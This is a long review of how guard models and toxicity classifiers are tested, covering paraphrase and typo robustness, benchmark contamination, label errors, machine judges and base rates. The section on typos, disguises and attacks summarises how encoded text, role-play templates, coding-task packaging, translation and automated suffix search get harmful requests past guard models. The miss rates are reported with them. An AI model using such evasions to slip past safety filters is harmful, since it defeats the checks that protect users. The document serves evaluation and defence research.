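A system that flags everything gets half the items right but none of the pairs. The difference between the two rates is the share of pairs in which the system allowed the harmful version and flagged the harmless one. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), some developers now train classifiers on minimally edited pairs. This may well improve the classifiers, but it also makes a good score on similar pairs weaker evidence of how they handle other kinds of wording.

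### Paraphrases that should change nothing

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested whether six open guard models change their verdicts when a chatbot's reply is paraphrased. They had a small language model rewrite chatbot replies in several ways, then used the same model to discard rewrites that changed the meaning. A reply counted as flipped if at least one paraphrase switched the verdict between safe and unsafe.

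For all six guard models, replies confidently rated safe flipped to unsafe less than 1% of the time. Replies confidently rated unsafe flipped to safe 36% to 75% of the time, depending on the model, which would let harmful replies through. There may not have been many replies confidently rated unsafe, since several of the rates are round figures like 50%, 60% and 75%.

The researchers then trained the models to be more consistent by calculating one target score for each set of paraphrases and pushing every version's score towards it. When the target was the plain average, flips became rare, but partly because the models drifted towards rating everything safe, and their accuracy on BeaverTails fell. A more cautious target worked better. It stayed close to the majority's scores when a few paraphrases were rated much safer than the rest.

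With the cautious target, flip rates fell by 58% on average, and by at least 45% for every model. These rates weight the confidently safe, ambiguous and confidently unsafe groups of replies equally, whatever their size, so they are not the share of all replies that flip. Accuracy on BeaverTails rose by about 1.6 percentage points on average (the published 2.5% is relative to the starting accuracy). The larger ShieldGemma model became about twice as consistent but still got only 49% of BeaverTails right.

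The gains carried over only partly to styles absent from the training, such as legalese and pirate talk. Labels flipped less often on confidently unsafe replies for all six models, but more often on confidently safe replies for three of them.

It is also unclear how many of the paraphrases kept the original meaning. On a standard set of sentence pairs with human ratings, only 64% of the pairs that the filter accepted at its working threshold were equivalent. A quarter of all pairs in that set are equivalent, so the filter was probably more precise on text that a model had written as a paraphrase. But one published example pairs an instruction to let nobody in with an instruction to prevent unauthorised access, and a guard model could reasonably score these differently because they mean different things.

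Some models also change their verdicts when nothing relevant has changed. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) measured this noise with a placebo that altered only the spacing in the user's request. They tested 19 guards for AI agents, which check each action that an agent is about to take. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b changed 12.7% of its verdicts under the placebo and 12% to 15% when the researchers reworded the request in English. Without the placebo, it would have seemed that the rewording caused all of these changes.

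Rewording prompts in English changed each general-purpose model's verdicts by an average of at most 1.4 percentage points, after subtracting the model's own noise. Translation had a larger effect, averaging from 1.5 points for French to 4.4 for Amharic among the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters. These averages can hide severe failures. In one case, translating a request into Turkish raised the share of the agent's steps that a guard blocked from 12% to 92%.

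The English result is far more reassuring than that of Pinneri and Louizos, but the two tests measure different things. Demirkiran and Ernstberger reworded the user's request but not the action being judged. The strongest guard they tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same verdicts without the request as it did with the original wording. Demirkiran and Ernstberger also counted each verdict separately, while Pinneri and Louizos counted a reply as flipped if the verdict on any of its paraphrases flipped. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of flipping, a reply with ten paraphrases would have about a 40% chance of being counted as flipped.

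### Typos, disguises and attacks

People trying to get past a guard model use other methods besides paraphrasing. In *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025) tested 15 models, 13 of them dedicated guard models, on 100 clearly unsafe prompts and 100 safe ones. They altered the text of the prompts and applied attacks that other researchers or users had designed to trick chatbots.

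The table averages the published miss rates over the 15 models. The middle column also averages over the different versions of each alteration. The last column gives the miss rate when an attacker can pick the most effective version for each request.

| Alteration to the unsafe prompts | Average miss rate | Miss rate with the best version per request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | – |
| Typos in keywords | 17% | 31% |
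| Disguised keywords | 18% | 42% |
| Indirect wording | 30% | one version only |
| Encoded text | 70% | 92% |
| Role-play and similar templates | 13% | 61% |
| Nested fictional scenes | 27% | 39% |
| Requests packaged as coding tasks | 61% | 92% |

IBM's four Granite Guardian models missed at most 5% of the unsafe prompts, even with the most effective typos. But typos also raised the share of safe prompts they flagged from between 1% and 3% to between 7% and 62%. The models seem to have partly learned to associate odd spelling with danger. A test with only unsafe prompts would not have revealed these false alarms, and an operator would have discovered them only when users made typos.

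Another guard model, MD-Judge, flagged every unsafe request inside the role-play templates, but also 89% of the safe ones. That false-positive rate may be acceptable to a service that prohibits all such templates. An unsafe request that gets past a guard model may still not produce a harmful answer, because the chatbot may refuse it.

### Average and worst-case robustness

The two columns of miss rates correspond to two definitions of robustness:

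average robustness = mean share of alterations that the system judges correctly, across items

worst-case robustness = share of items that the system judges correctly under every allowed alteration

Average robustness is the better guide to ordinary users, who make typos without trying to fool anyone. Worst-case robustness matters when someone can try one version after another and keep whatever works. Llama Guard 3 8B shows how far apart they can be. It missed 10% of the unsafe requests in the 84 role-play templates on average, yet for each of the 100 requests at least one template got through. If misses were independent and each version had a probability m of getting through, the chance that at least one of k versions succeeds would be:

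1 − (1 − m)^k

If m is 10% and k is 84, the chance of at least one miss is over 99.9%. If m is 1%, the chance is still 57%. Real misses are not independent, so some models did much better than these figures. A service can also reduce k by suspending accounts that keep triggering flags.

A fixed set of attacks can estimate average robustness well if its alterations resemble those the service receives. It can only set an upper limit on worst-case robustness, because a real attacker can use alterations outside the set. When Bassani and Sanchez used an automated search to find added text tailored to fool each guard, the average miss rate was 45% with the shortest additions and 96% with the longest they tried. The search requires access to the model's internals, which anyone who downloads an open model has.

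Only a guarantee that covers every allowed alteration can show that a system's accuracy will not fall below a given level. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) provided one for a large family of typos by converting the many misspelled versions of a sentence into a small number of codes. Across six general language tasks, the system kept an average accuracy of 71.3% against every typo in the family. An earlier defence that corrected typos reached 35.3% against one simple search for damaging typos, and a better search could only have lowered that figure.

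Published attacks are also weaker tests because developers can train on them. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* notes that defences tuned on a narrow selection of known attacks may not handle new ones. To check for this, Bassani and Sanchez reworded the attack that uses nested fictional scenes but kept its logic. The average miss rate rose from 27% to 75%. They conclude that the Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma models, which had resisted the original, may have been trained on it or on something similar.

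Granite Guardian's models flagged most harmless requests placed in the original scenes, which supports the view that they were reacting to the template. ShieldGemma flagged none of these requests, so it was not simply recognising the template. The new wording also got past models that had done badly on the old wording, which suggests that it was a stronger attack in general.

### New prompts and contaminated benchmarks

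In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. Its developer had claimed the top result on 8 of 14 public English benchmarks in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*. The 57-point drop raises doubts about the value of such results.

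Young suggests that the models may have trained on the benchmarks (*contamination*), but acknowledges that the data cannot prove it. One of at least two other possible causes is the mix of harmful and harmless prompts. The published totals imply that about 38% of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. (The study's list of sources would make the public share 43%, but that list adds up to 100 prompts too many.) A model that rarely flags anything will therefore look much worse on the new prompts, even if nothing else differs.

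Recall removes this effect and can be estimated from the published totals. The table gives ranges because the study does not report how many of the ten new harmless prompts each model got right.

| Model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
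| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point fall is almost entirely due to the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts, since it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both the public and new sets. Qwen3Guard's recall, the share of harmful prompts it caught, dropped from about 90% on the public prompts to about a third on the new ones. These figures are rough because there were only 145 new prompts, but Qwen3Guard's drop is too large to be due to chance.

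This could be because the new prompts are harder, though. The public prompts tend to state a harmful aim openly, while many of the new ones put it in a professional or personal setting. Some of the new "harmful" prompts would not break an ordinary safety policy. In one, a bereaved customer asks for a refund after the return period has ended. A shop's chatbot might have to refuse the refund, but a guard model that looks for violence, crime or self-harm should let the prompt through. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely, which shows that they applied the same rule, but not that the guard models' policies matched it.

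Young recommends judging guard models mainly by how little their performance drops on new prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B would then rank first, although it misses half of the harmful prompts and flags about a third of the harmless ones. A model that guessed at random would show no drop, so recall and the false alarm rate on new prompts would be more useful measures.

Stable accuracy on familiar prompts is no substitute for testing on new ones either. Young also ran five of the models on the same test prompts with seven instruction templates. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one point, which Young interprets as a sign of real understanding, but its accuracy fell the most on the new prompts.

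Contamination is possible because benchmark items do end up in training data. The training set in *TAP* (2026) includes 90 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, one of the public sources that Young used. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that its own guard model's training data overlapped with 21.3% of the Aegis-2.0 test prompts and 3.2% of ToxicChat. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), 196 of 1,000 BeaverTails prompts overlapped with a safety training corpus, 185 of them exactly. *ExpGuard* (2026) reports that 18.6% of its data nearly duplicates BeaverTails, because both drew on the same older collection.

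A test set can overlap with public data without inflating a detector's score, and a detector can fail on new prompts for reasons other than memorisation. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a detector had a perfect F1 of 1.000 on a test set that overlaps with public data and 0.000 on one it had not trained on, and treats this as evidence of memorisation. But the second set consists of plain harmful and harmless requests, so a detector designed to find attempts to manipulate a chatbot could score zero on it without having memorised anything.

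To separate the three causes, a researcher would first report recall and false alarms separately, which deals with the mix. Next, each public prompt would need a new twin with the same topic, framing and length, and labellers would judge both under the guard's own policy without knowing which was new. This would make the two sets about equally difficult. Finally, the developer would train two versions of the model that differ only in whether the training data include the public prompts, and test both versions on both sets:

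effect of exposure = (recall gain on public prompts) − (recall gain on new twins)

Each gain is the recall of the version trained on the public prompts minus the recall of the version that was not. Subtracting the gain on the twins accounts for anything general that the extra training might also have taught the model.

Removing test items that overlap with the training data takes less compute than retraining the model without the overlap. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) gives scores on full test sets and on the parts without overlap. Retraining is the stronger test, however, because the remaining items may be easier or harder than those removed. *StepGuard* (2026) reports a similar test for a guard that checks agents' actions. The guard's training data described tools similar to those in the benchmarks, so the researchers also tested a model trained on filtered data. Its performance did not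 fall systematically, which suggests that the overlap had not inflated the scores much. The Qwen Team could test Qwen3Guard the same way.

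## Wrong labels, disagreement and machine graders

The tests described so far compare a system's verdicts with labels and count every mismatch as the system's mistake, but sometimes the label is at fault. Labellers make careless mistakes and have lasting disagreements. In some data sets, the labels come from another model, which may make the same mistakes as the system under test. Labellers' careless mistakes mostly make good systems look worse than they are, while labels from a similar model can make a poor system look excellent.

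### How wrong labels change a score

Let a be the share of items that a system judges correctly and e the share that have a wrong label. Suppose the two kinds of error are unrelated. The verdict then matches the label if both are right or if both are wrong, because with only two possible answers, two wrong ones must be the same:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

When 14% of labels are wrong, a system that is right 95% of the time scores 82.4% (0.95 × 0.86 + 0.05 × 0.14). A perfect system would score 86%, and a system could score higher only by reproducing some of the labellers' errors.

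The formula rearranges to e + (1 − 2e)a, so the measured gap between two systems is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2e. At an error rate of 14%, a true lead of five points becomes 3.6 points. The better system still comes out ahead on average, but a tester needs almost twice as many items to show it with the same confidence ((1/0.72)² ≈ 1.9).

Recall can suffer much more than accuracy when violations are rare. Take 10,000 items of which 7% are violating, as in ToxicChat, and suppose labellers get a random 5% of all items wrong. They correctly mark 665 of the 700 violating items, but they also mark 465 harmless items as violating. A system with 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate would flag about 622 of these 1,130 items, so its measured recall would be 55%. (Labeller error distorts estimates of prevalence for the same reason.)

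All of this assumes unrelated errors. If c is the share of items on which the system and the label are both wrong, the general formula is:

measured accuracy = a − e + 2c

Wrong labels therefore raise the score above the true accuracy whenever c is more than half of e, that is, when the system repeats the mistake in the label on more than half of the mislabelled items. This is likely if the system learned from the same labellers or from the model that supplied the labels. In the example below, system A's errors are unrelated to the label errors, and system B repeats most of the label errors.

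| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90% | 85% |
| Wrong labels | 14% | 14% |
| System and label both wrong | 1.4% | 12% |
| Measured accuracy | 78.8% | 95% |

The worse system wins by 16 points. A larger test set would not help, because it would only measure the wrong number more precisely.

### An audit of benchmark labels

The 14% in these examples is close to a published figure. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) audited the labels of several benchmarks with a generative moderator that works like a trial. One language model argues that a chatbot's reply breaks a policy, another defends the reply, and a third gives the verdict. All three receive relevant passages from the written policies of OpenAI and MLCommons, a non-profit that maintains AI benchmarks.

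The researchers first examined why CourtGuard disagreed with some benchmark labels. They changed a label only if all three human auditors agreed with CourtGuard. This led them to change 22 of the 150 BeaverTails labels in their sample (14.67%) and 39 of the 270 ToxicChat labels (14.44%).

Requiring all three auditors to agree was sensible, because a disagreement might be CourtGuard's own mistake, and a single auditor might accept that mistake after reading a fluent argument for it. But all three reviewed CourtGuard's reasoning, so it could have influenced them in the same direction.

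Some of the changes seem to correct clear mistakes. A description of foxglove in BeaverTails was labeled unsafe even though it warned that the plant is toxic, and a realistic bomb threat in HarmBench was labeled safe. Others are debatable. When a user asked how to find "chop shops", which dismantle stolen cars, the chatbot suggested contacting the Los Angeles police and checking with junkyards and towing companies. The auditors changed the label from safe to unsafe, though many people would have kept it as safe.

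The 14% figure should not be read as the error rate of either benchmark, because the samples were balanced by category rather than drawn at random, and nobody checked the labels that CourtGuard accepted. Based on its published accuracy, CourtGuard accepted about 112 of the 150 BeaverTails labels. If 5% of those were wrong, the audit missed five or six errors.

The 14% figure could also be too high. Suleymanov and colleagues attribute most of the changes to differences in policy and say that the original labels were not necessarily wrong. ToxicChat's labels record whether a conversation was toxic or whether the user was trying to trick the chatbot, while the auditors asked whether the chatbot's reply broke a policy. Some replies were empty and so could not break a policy, but the original label may still have described the prompt correctly.

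The audit's design also favours CourtGuard. Every changed label turns one of CourtGuard's errors into a success, so its accuracy must rise by about the share of labels changed. It rose from 75% to 89% on BeaverTails and from 72% to 86% on ToxicChat. Across all eight benchmarks, CourtGuard scored 85.5% before the audit, slightly below the 85.7% scored by a method in which several copies of a Llama model vote. After the audit, CourtGuard led by 90.7% to 89.2%. Every other system also improved, which suggests that many of the changes were sound, but the auditors reviewed only the labels that CourtGuard disputed. A fairer audit would draw labels at random, including undisputed ones, and hide both the original label and the machine's argument from the auditors.

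### When people keep disagreeing

An audit of this kind assumes that each item has one correct label, but people often disagree about how to label hate speech and harassment. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier study in which people labelled 24,000 tweets with a reported agreement of 92%. A majority of labellers called 5% of the tweets hate speech, but that label was unanimous for only 1.3%. So at least one person dissented on about three quarters of the tweets that a majority considered hateful. The 92% covers all the tweets, so it can be high even though people disagreed about most of the possibly hateful ones.

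When people disagree about a label, test builders usually go with the majority. If three of five people call a comment toxic, the label is "toxic", and a classifier that flags it is scored as fully correct even though two of the five disagree. "The Disagreement Deconvolution" proposes measuring how many people would agree with the classifier instead of how many labels it matches.

Gordon and colleagues' method starts from each person's own labels instead of the majority's, then separates opinions from slips. They define a person's *primary label* as the answer that person would give most often if asked about the same item repeatedly. They then estimate the probability p that any single answer differs from the primary label. This is possible with many crowdsourced data sets because people were asked some questions twice to check that they were paying attention. If a person's slips are independent,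 two answers to the same question will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). People who contradict themselves on 18% of repeated questions therefore have a p of 10%. For data sets without repeated questions, the researchers approximate p from patterns in the table of who gave which label to which item.

Once p is known, one can estimate what people really think of each item. In simplified form, if a share q of the labels on an item are "toxic", the share of people whose primary label is "toxic" is:

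t = (q − p) / (1 − 2p)

This is the formula for measured accuracy, rearranged. With p at 10%, an item that 42% of labellers called toxic has a t of 40%, so the disagreement is almost entirely real. An item that 10% called toxic has a t of zero, so slips can explain all the disagreement. The last step compares the classifier's decision on each item with every person's primary label and recalculates the usual measures.

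On a well-known comment toxicity task from Jigsaw, this correction lowers the ROC AUC from 0.95 to 0.73. The lower figure is an upper limit, calculated for an imaginary classifier that predicts every majority label perfectly, so a real one would probably do somewhat worse. The correction hardly changes the scores for object recognition, where people mostly agree on what a picture shows. This is reassuring, because we could learn little about disagreement from a method that lowered every score.

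The 0.73 does not mean that a better classifier could be built. A platform has to either remove a comment or leave it up, so if its readers are split 60 to 40, either choice will displease at least 40% of them. The figure is also based on the people who labeled the data, who may differ from the users of any particular service.

Another well-known survey result also seems to show that people disagree about what is toxic. Only about half of the participants agreed that content was toxic when Perspective had scored it as 90% likely to be. Disagreement is one explanation, but the score itself may be another. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues explain in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (2026) that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores on data that was half toxic. If only one comment in ten is toxic, a score of 90% corresponds to a probability of 50%. Half of the comments with that score would then not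 be toxic, even if everyone agreed about every comment. Telling the two explanations apart would require checking whether readers were split over individual comments, or whether nearly all of them called some comments toxic and almost none called the others toxic.

### Whose opinion, or which rule

When labellers disagree, someone has to decide whose opinions count. Majority voting leaves that decision implicit, and small groups are outvoted. *Jury learning*, which Mitchell Gordon and other researchers proposed in 2022, makes it explicit. A model learns to predict how each labeller would judge a new item. The operator specifies the make-up of a jury, for example that half its members should belong to the group a comment targets. The system then picks labellers who match this make-up, predicts their votes and combines them into a verdict.

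The make-up of the jury can decide whether a comment stays up. Suppose 80% of the targeted group and 30% of everyone else consider a comment toxic. If the group makes up a tenth of the labellers, 35% of all labellers would call the comment toxic, and it would stay up under majority vote. On a jury drawn half from the targeted group, that share would rise to 55% and the comment would come down.

Predicting how a chosen jury would vote is a good way to find out which decisions depend on whose view the operator adopts. One weakness of using these votes as a test's answer key is that the test would grade one model against another model's predictions about people. Someone also has to choose the jury, and a platform could choose one that gives the verdicts it already wanted.

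A more basic objection is that opinion should not determine the label at all. On this view, a post either violates a policy or doesn't, and the labeller's job is to apply the text. Suleymanov and colleagues take this position, preferring strict adherence to a written policy over "crowd-sourced intuition". They are largely right about enforcement. Users can follow a rule they can read, and a reviewer hearing an appeal needs more than a poll of opinions to decide it. A moderator should leave up a post that breaks no rule, even if they find it repulsive.

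People still disagree after the rule is written down. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which giving people a definition of hate speech barely improved their agreement, and another in which moderators of a popular Reddit forum disagreed with each other about 29% of removed posts. In the CourtGuard study, three people applied a single MLCommons policy to chatbot replies from nine collections, most of them produced with a known attack. All three agreed on 87.7% of replies on average, but on only 64% of those from an attack that hides a harmful request behind indirect clues.

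Such splits can, however, help improve a written policy. If trained labellers applying the same policy still divide evenly over an item, the policy has probably not settled that kind of case, and its writers can amend it. Until they do, a test should report separate scores for the items on which labellers agree and those on which they split. A low score on the first set is the system's fault, but a low score on the second might only mean that the system interprets an ambiguous rule differently from a narrow majority of labellers. Neither score can be calculated if the test's builder publishes only the majority label, so Hartmann and colleagues are right to ask that disagreement be preserved.

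### Machine judges

Human labels are expensive, so many researchers now use a language model to do the grading. This is standard in tests of attacks on chatbots, where an automated attack can produce thousands of replies and a *judge* model classifies each one as harmful or not. Developers usually validate a judge by comparing its labels with human labels on a fixed set of replies, and agreement tends to be high.

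*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested whether that agreement holds under the conditions in which researchers use judges. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to four open chatbots, both directly and through several automated attacks. One judge, StrongREJECT, screened the replies. People then rated 6,642 of the replies it had classed as harmful, using a scale from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance) on which 3 or more counted as harmful. Only 1,437 of them, or 22%, scored 3 or more.

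The researchers then gave a balanced selection of 2,746 replies to four other judges, including the guard models Llama Guard 3 and Aegis. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing, which would be right half the time. HarmBench's own judge was right on 45% of the replies that Llama-3.1-8B gave to direct requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Moving the threshold did not help much. Another judge's ROC AUC on Llama's replies ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

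Mistakes by the human raters cannot explain results this poor. A check of 90 ratings by hired labellers found 95% agreement on whether a reply was harmful. If 5% of the labels were wrong, a judge that was right 90% of the time would score 86% against them.

The selection of replies explains much more. StrongREJECT had already flagged every reply in the study, rightly or wrongly, so the plain refusals that any judge would recognise were missing. If a first judge flags 100 of 1,000 replies and the other 900 are plain refusals, a second judge that gets all the refusals and 55 of the flagged replies right has an accuracy of 95.5% overall but 55% on the flagged replies. The high agreement in earlier validations and the near-chance result in this study can therefore both be correct. The judges are also mostly older, specialised models, and the study tested no proprietary ones, so the best models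 of late 2026 may do considerably better.

The low figure still matters because researchers count flagged replies as successful attacks. One attack, Best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request, which gives a judge many chances to flag a harmless reply by mistake. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. That correction may be too harsh where a judge flags many replies to the same request. If each flagged reply had an independent 22% chance of being harmful, there would be a 92% chance that a set of ten included at least one harmful reply. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged replies before counting an attack as successful.

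A panel of judges may not be much safer than a single judge, because judges can make the same mistakes. On several kinds of request, the judges were almost unanimous and still disagreed with the human raters. On replies that all the other judges got wrong, one judge's accuracy fell to 17%. If the judges' mistakes were unrelated, it would have stayed near its usual level of about half. This is the shared error c from the formula above. It also weakens the earlier check in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 agreed closely with each other but less well with the labels in Aegis. The labels may be wrong, but the two models may also share the same errors, and only people who apply the policy themselves can tell which.

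The researchers offer a reduced benchmark to make automated grading more reliable. It contains the 41 kinds of request that judges grade best, with an average accuracy of 70%. It should make comparisons of attacks more trustworthy, but it would be a poor test of a guard model because it leaves out the harms that are hardest for models to recognise.

### Perspective as labeller, filter and grader

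Researchers relied on a machine grader, Perspective, long before they switched to language models. It was free and fast and returned a simple score, which many studies treated as a measurement of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 83 tested it and another 140 used it as a measuring tool: 50 to study online discussion, 29 to filter training text for language models, and 61 to evaluate language models.

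Perspective's score for the same text could change over time because Jigsaw retrained the model. Retraining was reasonable, since slurs and code words change, but Jigsaw did it without version numbers or a full record of changes, so researchers could not tell which version had produced a given score. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of texts for testing whether language models produce toxic continuations. The collection had about 22,000 toxic prompts when it came out in 2020. Rescoring the same texts in February 2023 roughly halved that number and lowered average toxicity scores by 34%. Rescoring also changed the order of 37 language models on a widely used toxicity benchmark. A developer who compared a new model's score with an old model's published score could therefore have reported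 an improvement that came entirely from Jigsaw's update.

Using the same tool to train and grade a model causes a different problem. Some developers removed text from their training data if Perspective flagged it. Others used its scores as labels to train new classifiers, or to train language models to avoid toxic output. Researchers then graded many of the resulting models with Perspective, or with benchmarks that it had labelled. A model that had learned Perspective's mistakes would lose no marks for them. In the formula, c approaches e, and a system that copied Perspective perfectly would score 100% whatever its true accuracy.

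Perspective's mistakes were also systematic. It tended to overrate the toxicity of African-American English and of posts by LGBTQ people, and it scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. A filter with these biases removes some communities' ordinary speech from the training data, and a grader with the same biases cannot detect the loss. The comparison of 14 guard models discussed earlier drew all of its safe items and many of its unsafe ones from texts that Perspective had scored, so it also favors models that agree with Perspective.

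Hartmann and colleagues support the claim of circularity with a review of how researchers used Perspective. They did not measure how much the circularity inflated any score, and the effect probably varies a lot between benchmarks. They also point out that Perspective's faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published more about it than most companies do about their classifiers, so its closed competitors may be no better.

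Perspective closes on 31 December 2026, and after that nobody will be able to use it to score new text or check an old result. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million snippets of text from 77 data sets, which gives researchers a fixed reference but preserves Perspective's errors. The obvious replacements have some of the same weaknesses. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data, and the model behind the "latest" version of OpenAI's free classifier may change. Researchers who need a study to be repeatable should use a fixed version of an open model and check a sample of its outputs against human labels.

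### Why noisy training labels do less damage

Some evidence seems to make this less worrying. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) trained a small guard model called LeanGuard on 127,465 examples, then repeated the training with some of the labels randomly reversed, leaving the test labels unchanged.

| Training labels reversed | LeanGuard's average F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 83.04 |
| 10% | 82.16 |
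| 20% | 81.54 |
| 30% | 80.56 |

When almost a third of the training labels were wrong, one model's score fell by only about 2.5 points. T5, an older type of model, lost about 4.6 points with the same share of wrong labels. The size of the drop therefore depends on the model, though neither drop was drastic.

Wrong labels do less damage in training than in a test because a model learns from many similar examples at once. If it sees 100 similarly worded threats and 30 have the wrong label, it can still learn the right answer from the other 70. In a test, each verdict is scored against its own label, so correct labels on similar items can't make up for a wrong one. With 30% of the test labels wrong at random, a system that is right 95% of the time would score 68%, and the gap between any two systems would shrink by 60%. With enough items, the better system would still come first, but an operator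 couldn't use the score to find out how often the system fails.

Random reversal is also the mildest kind of labelling error. If labellers consistently mark reclaimed slurs as hateful, all 100 similar examples are wrong and the model learns the mistake. Na did not test consistent errors like this. If the test labels contain the same mistake, the score will not fall, as happened with models that learned from Perspective and were then graded by it. LeanGuard's F1 scores depend partly on BeaverTails and ToxicChat, the two datasets in which CourtGuard's auditors changed about one label in seven.

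Expert time is therefore better spent on test labels than on training labels. If a company's policy specialists can review 2,000 items, they could check a whole test set of the size most benchmarks use, but less than 2% of LeanGuard's training data.

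## Random samples of real posts and changes of time, place and policy

Even a test set with perfect labels covers only the posts someone chose for it. A platform will receive different posts, from other countries and later months, and may judge them under a new policy. To find out how well a test score predicts performance under these new conditions, researchers either label random samples of real posts or keep most of a test fixed and change one thing, such as the language, the kind of harm or the written rules.

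### Three kinds of shift

In a *content shift*, the posts change but the rule for judging them does not. After an election, for example, users may post insults built on the names of politicians who were unknown when developers trained the hate speech detector.

In a *base rate shift*, hateful and harmless posts look the same as before, but their proportions change. In the week after a terrorist attack, hateful posts might rise from 0.5% to 3% of the total.

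In a *rule shift*, the correct label for the same post changes. For example, a football forum that has always let fans insult each other might ban insults.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | P(post) | P(violating, given the post) | Label new posts and test again |
| Base rate | P(violating) | What violating and harmless posts look like | Recalculate precision and perhaps move the threshold |
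| Rule | P(violating, given the post) | P(post) | Relabel old posts under the new rule |

A base rate shift is the easiest to handle because the operator can recalculate precision in advance. For a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false alarm rate, a rise in the base rate from 0.5% to 3% would lift precision from 8% to 36%. Nobody can calculate the effect of a content shift without labelling some of the new posts. These shifts tend to happen together. When an operator moves a detector from the United States to Nigeria, the topics, the share of hate and the meanings of some words all change.

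### One day of tweets in eight languages

In *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a test set from random tweets. They started with all the tweets from the 24 hours beginning on 21 September 2022, about 375 million, and removed retweets. They then drew 20,000 at random for each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and each of four countries where people mostly tweet in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States), 240,000 in all.

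Three people labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. A hateful tweet attacks or threatens people for belonging to a group, including a political group. An offensive tweet insults someone or swears without such an attack or threat. All three labellers agreed on 93.4% of tweets, but because hateful tweets are rare, this is weak evidence of how well they agreed on those. Using the majority label removes most careless mistakes. If each labeller independently marked 1% of harmless tweets as hateful, the majority would be wrong on only about six in every 20,000 harmless tweets.

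On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. The share ranged from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Offensive tweets were more common than hateful ones, by a factor ranging from 2.5 in French to 19 in Portuguese.

Tonneau and colleagues ran Perspective, a selection of open hate speech detectors and two general language models on the HateDay tweets, HateCheck's functional tests and large collections of academic hate speech data. Average precision across all the models was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic sets and 9.4% on HateDay. The researchers conclude that the older tests greatly overestimate how well detectors work in practice.

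### How much of the fall is arithmetic

A detector that ranks posts at random has an average precision roughly equal to the share of posts that are hateful, so the score expected by chance differs greatly across the three tests. About 69% of HateCheck's cases are hateful. The share in English academic datasets is 31%, according to *NAIJAHATE* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024), a related study of Nigerian tweets. The middle row below is rough because it applies this English figure to all languages.

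| Test | Average precision | Random ranking | Multiple of chance | Highest possible multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | 87.2% | about 69% | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Academic sets | 40% | about 31% | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| HateDay | 9.4% | 0.7% | 13 | 143 |

The detectors did best on HateDay when measured against chance. But this comparison unfairly favors HateDay, because even a perfect detector could only reach 1.5 times chance on HateCheck. A better comparison would keep a detector's error rates fixed and change only the base rate.

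In HateDay's results on human review, the 10% of tweets that the best detector scored highest contained 70% to 90% of all the hate for most languages and countries. If they contained 80%, the detector was flagging about 9.5% of harmless tweets, and its precision was 5.6%. With the same recall and false alarm rate on a set that is 31% hateful, its precision would be 79%. For the top 1% of tweets, which contained about 30% of the hate, the same calculation gives a precision of 21% on HateDay and 94% on the set that is 31% hateful.

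On the real academic sets, the detectors that did best on each language in HateDay had an average precision of only 19% to 66%. The lower base rate therefore seems to explain more than the whole fall. The calculation is rough, because average precision covers the whole ranking and academic sets in other languages may contain less hate. But even if only 15% of an academic set were hateful, the two precision figures would be 60% and 87%.

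So the detectors were probably better at detecting hate in ordinary tweets than in academic data. Researchers often collect academic data by searching for slurs and the names of targeted groups, so the harmless items contain the same words as the hateful ones. Most random tweets contain none of these words.

Whatever its cause, low precision is a serious problem for anyone who wants to delete hate speech automatically. The best detector did not achieve both precision and recall above 50% at any threshold, in any language or country. A platform that used one of these detectors without human review would either miss at least half of the hate speech or be wrong in at least half of its deletions.

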